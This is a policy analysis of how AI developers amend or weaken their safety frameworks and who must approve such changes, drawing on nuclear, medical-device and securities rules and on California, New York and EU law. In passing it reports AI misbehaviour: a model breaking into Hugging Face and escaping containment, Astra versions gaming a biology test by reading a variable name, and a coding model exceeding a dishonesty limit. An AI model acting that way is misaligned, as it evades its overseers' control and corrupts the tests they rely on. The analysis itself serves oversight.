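The main objection to all these options is that people often notice a threshold's flaws only when a model gets close to it. The commenter who debated Greenblatt argued that a company may understand a risk better as the decision approaches, and may then reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. Outsiders would still see a last-minute weakening, even if the company's judgement was unbiased.

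OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI discovered this problem with its safeguards late. The discovery called for stricter rules, and none of these options would have delayed them.

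Tests can also turn out to be faulty in ways that justify replacing them. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI gave models five proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without telling them that only one did. Some early versions of Astra inferred this from a variable name in the test software. In the report on Astra, OpenAI retired this test and another, and introduced three new ones to help judge whether a model had reached the Critical level in biology.

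OpenAI changed tests in the middle of assessing Astra, which might look like an attempt to get a better result, but it published the model's results on both the old and the new tests. Astra scored 0 percent on the retired protein test, where the warning level was 30 percent. It also stayed below the warning level on the other retired test and all three new ones. The new warning levels were preliminary, though OpenAI had surveyed 14 outside experts to help set them.

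Other companies could do the same when they replace a test late. If the old and new tests disagreed, the more cautious result would count until the notice period ended. A company could make an exception for a test that was plainly broken, but it would have to provide evidence of the fault.

A delay can also do harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If a rule required a safeguard that proved far too strict, those people could go without the model's help during a 60-day notice period. The company would also lose revenue and might be tempted to reinterpret the rule instead of waiting to change it, so the notice period should cover interpretations that weaken the rule as well.

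The commenter's broader objection was that people should not treat a voluntary policy like a law that the company has to follow until it gives notice. In a voluntary system, the commenter argued, each company decides for itself what is safe, and its policy is mainly a way to tell the public its current thinking.

That argument is stronger for a policy that a company presents only as a description of its current plans. Anthropic had presented version 2.2 as a public commitment, and a commitment is worth little if the company can change it whenever it is about to have to keep it. Greenblatt thought a late weakening could be acceptable but should count against a company by default, particularly if the company did not explain the timing well. A notice period would turn that default into a rule, with exceptions for when waiting is dangerous.

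### An emergency exception that expires

Suppose attackers are using a newly discovered flaw to break into hospitals, and a developer's unreleased model could help repair the hospitals' software. The company's framework bars outside access until the developer finishes a six-week test. Waiting 60 days to amend that rule could do more harm than giving a few trusted defenders access immediately.

An emergency exception could let the company do this under four conditions:

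- It publishes the change and its reasons the same day, leaving out only details that would help attackers.
- It names the models and uses that the exception covers.
- It explains what harm would probably occur during the normal notice period.
- The exception ends automatically after a fixed time, and the company cannot renew it on its own.

Without the last condition, a company could use the exception to avoid the notice period altogether. Suppose the normal notice period is 60 days and starts when the exception does. If the exception also lasted 60 days, the weaker rule would apply from the first day and never lapse. If it lasted 30 days, the old rule would return for the remaining 30 unless someone outside the management team approved an extension.

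A planned release date should not count as an emergency, so Anthropic's change in May 2025 would not have qualified on the reasons Anthropic gave. Those reasons did not identify any harm from keeping the old security standard for another two months. Competition alone should not count either, since a rival is almost always about to release something.

The exception should also be limited to steps the company can undo. When the exception expires, the company can stop a training run or withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't take back published weights.

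## Who should have to approve a weakening?

Advance notice gives people time to object to a weaker rule, but the company can still adopt it unless someone with the power to block it does. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives and directors hold that power, and neither company needs approval from an auditor or a government body.

### Informed, consulted, approving or holding a veto

Suppose a developer wants to raise a threshold. If it only has to inform a group of trustees, they may learn of the change after it takes effect. If it has to consult them, they can argue against the draft, but the developer can still adopt it. If they must sign off, the old threshold stays until they agree to the new one. If they have a veto, the new threshold takes effect unless they block it.

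Requiring the trustees to sign off on a weakening is safer than giving them a veto, because the old threshold stays in place if they do nothing. With only a veto, the new threshold would take effect if they were too busy to meet.

A body can also have little say over the text of a framework but a lot over releases, or over who sits on the board:

| Body | Say over a change to the framework | Other powers |
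|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Propose it | Approve most Risk Reports |
| Anthropic's board | Approves it | Must approve Risk Reports that lean heavily on rivals' behaviour |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consulted | Must approve those reports and the choice of outside reviewers, and appoints most of the board |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Consulted | Recommends whether to release a model |
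| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Approves it | Decides on releases |
| OpenAI's board | Can reverse it | Can reverse release decisions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Unclear | Can halt a release |

Google DeepMind has published much less. Under its framework, an internal body approves the safety case for a model past a threshold, but no known public rule specifies who must approve a change to the framework itself. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who want to release a model could also loosen the rule preventing its release.

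### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot stop

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. If a report covers a highly capable model, the Trust can also make a review compulsory by declaring that the public version leaves out too much.

But all of these rights are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend after merely consulting the trust. The board therefore does not need the trust's approval to remove the trust's right to approve a report. Anthropic also does not commit in the policy to publishing the trust's advice on an amendment, so if the trustees objected, the public may never learn of it.

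The trust's main power is over the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three. If the directors approved a weakening that the trustees opposed, the trustees could replace those four directors, and the new majority could restore the old rule. That is a drastic response to one amendment, and Anthropic could already be selling a model before the new directors took their seats.

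The trust can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. One of its four seats was vacant on 7 October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board before the company's stock market listing. If the three directors elected by shareholders had supported a weakening and the trust's three had opposed it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie. The writer expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the listing, so this arrangement may have changed.

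### How independent are the trustees?

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, it described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and noted that they hold no equity. Unlike an executive with shares, they therefore don't lose money if a delay lowers the share price.

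However, the founders helped choose the first trustees, and a body that elects its own members can preserve the outlook of the people who started it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

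Shareholders may also be able to dissolve the trust. Under the charter that loops examined, shareholders could not convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. But the agreement governing the trust is not public, and loops presumed that it lets a large majority of shareholders end the arrangement. If so, trustees might hesitate to block a very profitable model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure.

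Even independent trustees need help to understand what they are approving. An economist or an astrophysicist can question the evidence for a change, but might not notice that a few new words in the definition of automated research make the threshold harder to reach. The trust gets regular briefings from Anthropic, which also proposes the changes.

### What the attorneys general secured at OpenAI

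OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is weaker than Anthropic's trust. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A member who opposed a weakening could lose their seat within a year. OpenAI also states in its Preparedness Framework that the group cannot "filibuster" a decision by management.

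The board's Safety and Security Committee has more authority. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. That October, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted conditions that strengthened the committee.

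The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI includes these terms:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
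- The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

Delaware secured similar terms. According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, the nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and the company must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the state's attorney general will get advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

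These conditions protect the committee better than they protect the framework. OpenAI's foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to moving the company's headquarters out of the state, but the memorandum requires no such notice before OpenAI weakens its rule on halting development.

### Does the committee have to approve changes to the framework?

The committee's approval right covers the company's "safety and security processes and practices" for developing and releasing models. Read in its ordinary sense, that phrase includes the Preparedness Framework. On this reading, every weakening of the framework needs the committee's approval, which gives the committee more power than Anthropic's trust has.

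But OpenAI's own documents give the committee a smaller role. Under the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, the committee has "visibility" into the company's processes and can review decisions. Under the newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal department manages updates, and the company presents material ones to the committee "for oversight". OpenAI does not state in that framework that the committee must agree to them.

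The contract might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published the relevant wording or explained how it interprets "safety and security", according to a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August will be the framework's first revision since the contract was due. OpenAI could remove the doubt by saying whether the committee had to approve the new text.

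The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. This testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than an untested written rule would be, although the public doesn't know which models were involved or what worried the committee.

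Not For Private Gain still doubted that the committee could oversee the company properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The group also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models before the models broke into Hugging Face in July. The committee cannot weigh those failures when it considers a new rule unless it knows about them.

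The foundation also has divided interests. When the group wrote its review, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. In September the foundation appointed a second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. But the foundation owns 26 percent of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion. It funds its charitable work from that stake, so a long pause could reduce what it has to give away.

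### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Anyone who approves a change depends on the people who prepare the evidence. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI gave much of this work to its preparedness team, which maintained the framework, reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group and recommended changes.

OpenAI denies an August 2026 Financial Times report that it had disbanded this team. It told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

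According to both accounts, one change was that OpenAI had assigned responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. Constantin inferred that no single team now had a complete view, though Jain could provide one if the senior staff's work is combined in her office.

The arrangement matters more for revisions that affect several dangers at once. A biology specialist can judge a new threshold for biological weapons. But if OpenAI shortened its testing schedule for every danger, someone would have to add up the effects across all the subjects and explain them to the committee.

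### Requiring more votes

A company could require a supermajority of its directors to approve any weakening. If a simple majority is enough at Anthropic, the three directors elected by shareholders need to persuade only one of the four chosen by the trust. They would have to persuade two if a weakening needed five of the seven votes, and three if it needed six.

The company should count all the seats, including empty ones, when it calculates a two-thirds majority. Otherwise, a vacancy could make a weakening easier to pass, because two-thirds of seven directors is five votes, but two-thirds of six is only four.

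If weakening a commitment requires a supermajority of directors, whoever chooses the directors could control the vote by appointing people who agree with management. Directors would also need a redline showing what would change and an assessment from someone who had not proposed the change. Even then, the supermajority rule does little if the directors all overlook the same problem, or if they all think that falling behind a rival would be worse than weakening the commitment.

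Their approval of the text also has little effect if executives can decide how to apply it. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. They thought this would be a relatively small burden and would make the company meaningfully more accountable.

### Giving the decision to a body without shares

Anthropic could make a larger change by editing a few words in its amendment rule, so that the board needs the trust's agreement to approve a weakening, instead of approving it "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees could then block one bad amendment without replacing any directors.

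To judge a proposed weakening, Anthropic's trustees would need the draft change, the evidence behind it and a technical adviser whom Anthropic did not choose. The founders could still influence them through the choice of who serves, and shareholders might be able to remove them. The trustees might also approve nearly every change to save their authority for a more serious dispute, which might never come.

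A more modest reform would be to publish the trust's advice whenever Anthropic weakens the policy. Anthropic (2026) already ends its annual *Public Benefit Report* with commentary from the trust, which could include any objections to the year's amendments. The trustees still could not stop a change, but the board would find it harder to ignore their advice.

### Sign-off by an auditor or a government institute

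An outside auditor might be less attached to the company's plans, but could come to depend on the fees the company pays. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports address part of this problem. The ban on financial interests extends to the people who do the review and anyone above them in their organisation, and none of them can have close personal ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also says it will avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for companies like itself.

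California's agreement with OpenAI also lets the attorney general hire experts to examine a major structural change when OpenAI's foundation gives notice of one, and charge the foundation for their work. A similar rule for safety frameworks would be useful because it would make the company pay for the audit without letting it choose the auditor.

The auditor would need the unredacted test results as well as the draft, because without them it could not tell whether a threshold was too strict or merely inconvenient. The auditor might also lack the skill to do the job. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its Risk Reports, and calls its own reviews an experiment.

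A government institute could have the authority and the security clearances that a private auditor lacks. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. An institute that did this work would already have much of the evidence it needed to judge a change in the rules.

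But governments also buy AI and use it in war. An institute might approve a weakening because the military wanted the model, or refuse one to punish a company that had criticised the government. Its approval would also officially endorse a weak rule. To limit these dangers, it could publish its reasons and be required to judge only whether the change raised the risk.

### Letting staff see and contest drafts

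Employees often know more about a model than directors or auditors do. Anthropic shows its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. OpenAI employees can request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Neither company promises in its framework to show staff a draft amendment.

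A company could give its staff 14 days to comment on any proposed weakening of its commitment to pause. If, say, 5 percent of the technical staff objected, the board would have to answer in writing before it voted. Staff would need a marked-up copy of the changes, the reasons for them and a way to object without giving their names to their managers.

Letting employees comment on a proposed weakening would expose mistakes, but employees are not neutral. Many own shares or hope to, and they may feel loyal to the executives. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The episode still shows that staff may side with management against the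 people who oversee it, so a right to comment should supplement, not replace, another body's approval.

### The case against an outside veto

Directors have a legal duty to use their own judgement. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, they must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's public mission. A board that let an outsider make that judgement could be accused of neglecting its duty.

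OpenAI's restructuring shows that a company can address at least part of this problem in its charter, the document that sets out its directors' powers. OpenAI's charter limits what directors may consider in safety decisions, and a separate contract gives the foundation's committee its approval right. A veto with a similar legal basis would be more secure than one in a voluntary policy, but harder to create, because shareholders or other parties might have to agree.

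Outside approval also takes time. Even the 30 days that Anthropic gives reviewers of its Risk Reports would be too long to wait to fix a broken test. A company could avoid most of the delay by requiring approval only for weakenings, not for routine changes to test questions and software. The approving body, not the company, should decide which changes count as weakenings.

A harder problem is that companies may promise less if they cannot easily take a promise back. OpenAI's two frameworks suggest this danger is real. OpenAI can face penalties in California for failing to follow its newer Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain found narrower and weaker than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. For example, the newer framework does not include the promise to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI says it wrote that framework to meet baseline legal requirements,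 so the threat of penalties may not be the only reason it promised less.

A veto could also keep a promise formally in place after the company has stopped believing in it. Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to drop its pause commitment openly than to keep it and rely on the competitor clause, which would have given the company a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. If the trust had been able to block the withdrawal, Anthropic might have relied on the clause instead.

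For this reason, sign-off on amendments should also cover the use of exceptions. If it does, there is a good case for giving sign-off to a body with no shares in the company when a change affects the parts of the framework that decide whether the company must stop, such as its thresholds, its competitor clause and the consequence of missing safeguards. The board can handle the rest. If a company promises less as a result, people will at least be able to rely on the commitment it publishes.

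The approval rule also has to cover changes to itself. If Anthropic's board could repeal the requirement for the trust's sign-off by an ordinary amendment, it could then weaken the threshold without the trust's approval.

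## How do nuclear, medical-device and securities rules control changes?

If only changes that weaken a commitment need outside approval, someone has to tell those changes apart from routine edits. US nuclear and medical-device regulators do this by setting out which changes a company can make alone and which need permission. The US securities regulator lets a listed company change or waive its code of ethics for senior officers without permission, but the company must tell the public within days.

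### What a nuclear plant can change without permission

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a document called the final safety analysis report. It describes the plant, analyses possible accidents and shows that the safety equipment would do its job. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can depart from that description on its own only if the change leaves the technical specifications in its licence intact and meets none of eight criteria. It must get a licence amendment first if the change would:

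- make an accident that the report covers more than minimally more frequent
- make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a different type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
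- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis that the operator used to show that the plant is safe.

Meeting any one criterion is enough, so an operator can't make up for one accident becoming more frequent by making another less severe. AI developers often strengthen some parts of a framework and weaken others in the same revision, and a similar rule would stop them from presenting the result as an overall improvement.

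The last criterion can apply even if nothing in the plant changes. Suppose an operator has calculated that a pipe would reach 300 degrees in an accident, and the limit is 310. The operator then recalculates with a new computer model and gets 280. The margin appears to have grown from 10 degrees to 30, and the operator could use up the extra 20 degrees with later changes. The operator can therefore adjust its method on its own only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". It can switch to another method only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has approved that method for the purpose.

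Under a rule like this, Anthropic could have replaced the autonomy tasks named in its first policy only if it showed that the new tasks gave results at least as cautious as the old ones. Its belief that the new tasks were a stronger test would not have been enough.

The operator must also write an evaluation explaining why each change did not need an amendment. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and records of changes to procedures for five years. It sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC says its inspectors use the records to confirm that changes were appropriate. This lets them check decisions not to ask for permission, which a company might otherwise never write down.

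One weakness is that the operator compares each change with the updated safety report, which already includes its earlier changes. If ten changes each made an accident 1 percent more frequent, and each increase counted as minimal, the accident would end up about 10 percent more frequent.

The rule may also become looser. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that operators with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could also make some changes to those methods without the regulator's review, which is now required. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". AI developers give much the same reason for revising their frameworks. But the NRC published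 its proposal on 16 July and took comments until 31 August, and no major AI developer promises the public that much notice before it loosens a rule.

### How device makers get changes approved in advance

Makers of medical software often want to retrain it as they collect more data. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which Congress added in December 2022, a company can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

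Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its plan should have three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists each planned change, such as retraining the software on new photographs once a year.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, and tell users about updates. It also sets the pass marks in advance. For example, the new version might have to catch at least 95 percent of melanomas in photographs it has never seen.
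- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will keep the risks under control.

The guidance is not binding, though some of it restates binding law. The FDA reissued it in August 2025 and recommends the same three parts.

If a new version fails its tests and the company cannot resolve the problem, the company should record the failure and not release the change. It should also compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This guards against the gradual decline that the nuclear rule could allow. A version only slightly worse than the last might still be much worse than the device the FDA approved.

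A plan cannot cover every change. The mole software must keep its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to turn it into a test for eye disease. The FDA also expects most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for to be too hard to assess in advance. It recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. If the company makes a planned change but skips the planned tests, it will probably need a new application.

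If a company departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and could seek to seize it or ask a court for an injunction. The company usually needs approval to change the plan, so it can't avoid an inconvenient test by removing it from the plan first. The FDA recommends submitting the new plan with a summary of the changes and, where practicable, a marked-up copy.

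AI developers could use such plans for changes to their tests. Anthropic stopped requiring its board to approve tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed so often. The board could instead have approved a plan that let staff replace a test if the new one flagged every earlier model that the old one had flagged. Staff could then have improved their tests every week without asking the board again, but would have needed its approval for a more lenient test.

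A competitor clause is also a change a company plans in advance, but it would be poorly suited to this kind of plan. The FDA describes suitable changes as those meant to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, whereas a competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards.

### Why an unenforced rule counts as a waiver

Listed companies in the United States use *Form 8-K* to report important events between their regular financial reports, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces its requirements. Item 5.05 of the form covers the code of ethics for a company's chief executive and its most senior finance and accounting officers. If the company amends a relevant part of the code, it must disclose the date and nature of the amendment. If it waives a rule for one of these officers, it must disclose the date and nature of the waiver and name the officer.

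The company has four business days to do this. It can post the information on its website instead of filing the form if it announced that plan in its last annual report. It must then leave the notice up for at least 12 months and keep a copy for at least five more years. Technical and administrative edits are exempt, although updates and clarifications have become the most common kind of filing.

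The SEC defines a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. An implicit waiver is the company's "failure to take action within a reasonable period of time" after an executive officer learns of such a departure. Suppose the code bars the finance chief from owning shares in a supplier. If the board lets her keep some, the company has granted a waiver. If the chief executive learns of the shares and the company does nothing for months, it has granted an implicit waiver. The company must disclose both kinds, even if it has not edited the code.

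AI developers have no such duty for their safety frameworks. Item 5.05 would not normally apply to them, even at a listed company, because they are not usually part of a code of ethics for senior officers.

A similar rule would have covered xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. If executives knew the score when they approved the release, they waived the limit. If they learned of the score later and did nothing, they waived it implicitly. In both cases, xAI would have had to disclose the departure as well as the score. A redline could not have revealed the departure, because it shows only changes to a policy's text.

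The rule would have worked less well for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI argued that its framework did not require safeguards against misalignment for that model, so it saw no departure to report. Under Item 5.05, the company first judges whether a departure is material, and an AI developer could similarly avoid disclosure by reading its own framework narrowly.

To close this gap, a developer could treat a disputed reading of a rule as a possible waiver. Once a senior executive learned that staff or outsiders had a reasonable, stricter reading, the company would have a fixed time to follow that reading or publish its reasons for rejecting it. This period should also start if the person in charge of the framework learns of the stricter reading first. Otherwise, staff could delay disclosure by not telling the executives.

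### A screening test for safety frameworks

The test below combines parts of the three systems. It is an illustration, and no developer or regulator is known to use it. A developer would answer the questions for each change in a revision, comparing the new text with both the previous version and the original.

| Question | Where it comes from | What happens if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change loosen a limit, such as a threshold or the list of attackers that security must stop? | The nuclear criterion on barriers | An outside body must approve it. |
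| 2. Does it make a dangerous model more than minimally more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards? | The nuclear criteria on accidents and malfunctions | An outside body must approve it. |
| 3. Does it drop or replace a test without meeting pass marks approved in advance? | The nuclear criterion on methods, and the FDA's plans | An outside body must approve it. |
| 4. Has the company already departed from the old rule? | The securities rule on waivers | The company must disclose the departure within four business days of learning about it. |

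If the first three answers are no, the developer can make the change alone, but it has to publish a written evaluation that explains each answer. The nuclear criterion on barriers covers any alteration of a limit, but the first question covers only loosening, so that a developer can tighten a rule immediately.

Three changes from 2025 would have had different results:

| Change | 1. Looser limit? | 2. More danger? | 3. Weaker testing? | 4. Earlier departure? | Result |
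|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its level 3 security standard (May) | Yes | Disputed | No | Unknown | Needs approval |
| OpenAI narrows its promise to test fine-tuned models (April) | No | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Needs approval, and perhaps disclosure |
| Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation (September) | No | No | No | None known | Can go ahead with a written evaluation |

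Anthropic could have argued that its change added little danger, because it did not consider theft by insiders a major part of the risk. That argument might have satisfied the second question but not the first, which makes no exception for small changes. Comparing the change with the first version of the policy would also have shown that Anthropic had already excluded some state attackers in 2024. An outside body might still have approved the change, but it would have considered both exclusions together.

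To pass the third question, OpenAI would have needed evidence that tests on fine-tuned models were unnecessary. It could have tested several earlier models with and without fine-tuning and shown that the simpler tests gave equally cautious warnings, if an outside body had approved this standard beforehand. The fourth question matters here because Adler had found little public evidence that OpenAI was running the tests it had promised. If it was not, it should have disclosed this when its executives found out, rather than waiting for a revision that narrowed the promise.

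Google DeepMind's new threshold would have passed screening easily, and the company could have applied it the same day. But the company also "sharpened" its other thresholds in that version, and would have had to screen each of those edits separately in case any loosened a limit.

### Where the comparison fails

Judging whether a change increases risk only minimally is much harder for an AI model than for a reactor. A nuclear operator starts with a detailed list of accidents, and engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to estimate a normal rate from. They therefore can't calculate whether removing a safeguard makes a catastrophe 1 percent more likely or twice as likely, and two honest experts could disagree about whether the increase is minimal.

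Developers can measure narrower things, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and use those figures as a baseline. A drop in the refusal rate from 92 to 85 percent would then count as a weakening. But a company could keep that rate steady while its protection against a skilled attacker worsened, so the written evaluation would still need expert judgement.

The FDA's approach depends on each device having an intended use, which limits what the plan can cover. A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and its users keep finding new uses for it. A developer can plan changes to a particular biology test in advance, but it cannot list everything a future model might be able to do. An FDA-style test would therefore work better for changes to the framework itself than for deciding whether an old framework suits a new kind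 of model.

The three systems also depend on regulators that can check what a company says. NRC inspectors can examine a plant and its records. The FDA reviews a plan before the company uses it, and the SEC can ask for copies of old notices. A board or an outside trust could approve changes to an AI framework, but either would rely on the developer for most of its information.

The regulators' legal powers also give companies a reason to answer honestly. A device maker that ignores its approved plan can lose the right to sell its product. A developer that answered no to every question in the test would mainly risk its reputation, unless an AI law required it to justify the change or penalised false answers.

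## What does the law require when a developer changes its safety framework?

California's law and the EU's code of practice on safety frameworks already apply, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require a developer that changes its framework to give reasons. None of them bans all weakening, though the EU code limits how much a developer can weaken its framework.

### What the three texts require

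The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

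A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define that term (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to count. Anthropic called its exclusion of sophisticated insiders "a minor revision", and might have decided that the change didn't need a justification.

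New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature replaced the text with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which copies much of California's wording, including the 30-day rule. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

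The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that does not adopt the code must show that it complies by other means. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

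| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: safety chapter of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, and enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
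| Which changes count | A "material modification", with no definition | The same | Any update |
| Deadline | Publish within 30 days | The same | Give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it |
| Reasons | A published justification | The same | A changelog that describes how and why the text changed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

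The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but departing from the Code of Practice does not necessarily break the Act. The Commission can also demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The American penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. Gallagher wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million. A state could seek more than $1 million by alleging several violations, but neither state law specifies how to count them. If a developer used a model for ten days in breach of its framework, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or ten.

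### Does any of them forbid a weakening?

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that it "will stop" training a model if safeguards are missing. On 1 March, it changes this to "will consider stopping", and the next day it resumes training a model it had paused.

Under California's law, the developer has until 31 March to publish the new text and a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, so the developer could write that it needed to keep up with its rivals. The developer must follow its framework, but the framework now allows it to continue training. Weakening the framework would not itself violate the law, but the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had resumed training before it changed the text, published the change late, or misled the public about it. New York's law would give the same result.

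The 30-day delay matters less for a public release. By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The developer would struggle to write that report honestly without revealing that the rules had changed. No such report is due when a developer resumes training or starts using a model internally. For internal use, it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The public could therefore learn of the weaker rule weeks after the developer started relying on it.

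The original RAISE Act would have required more detail than the amended law does. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a developer's safety protocol would have had to specify its protections against critical harm, describe its testing and name the senior staff responsible for compliance. The amended law requires the developer to describe in detail how it handles thresholds and safeguards, but lets the developer decide what those thresholds and safeguards are.

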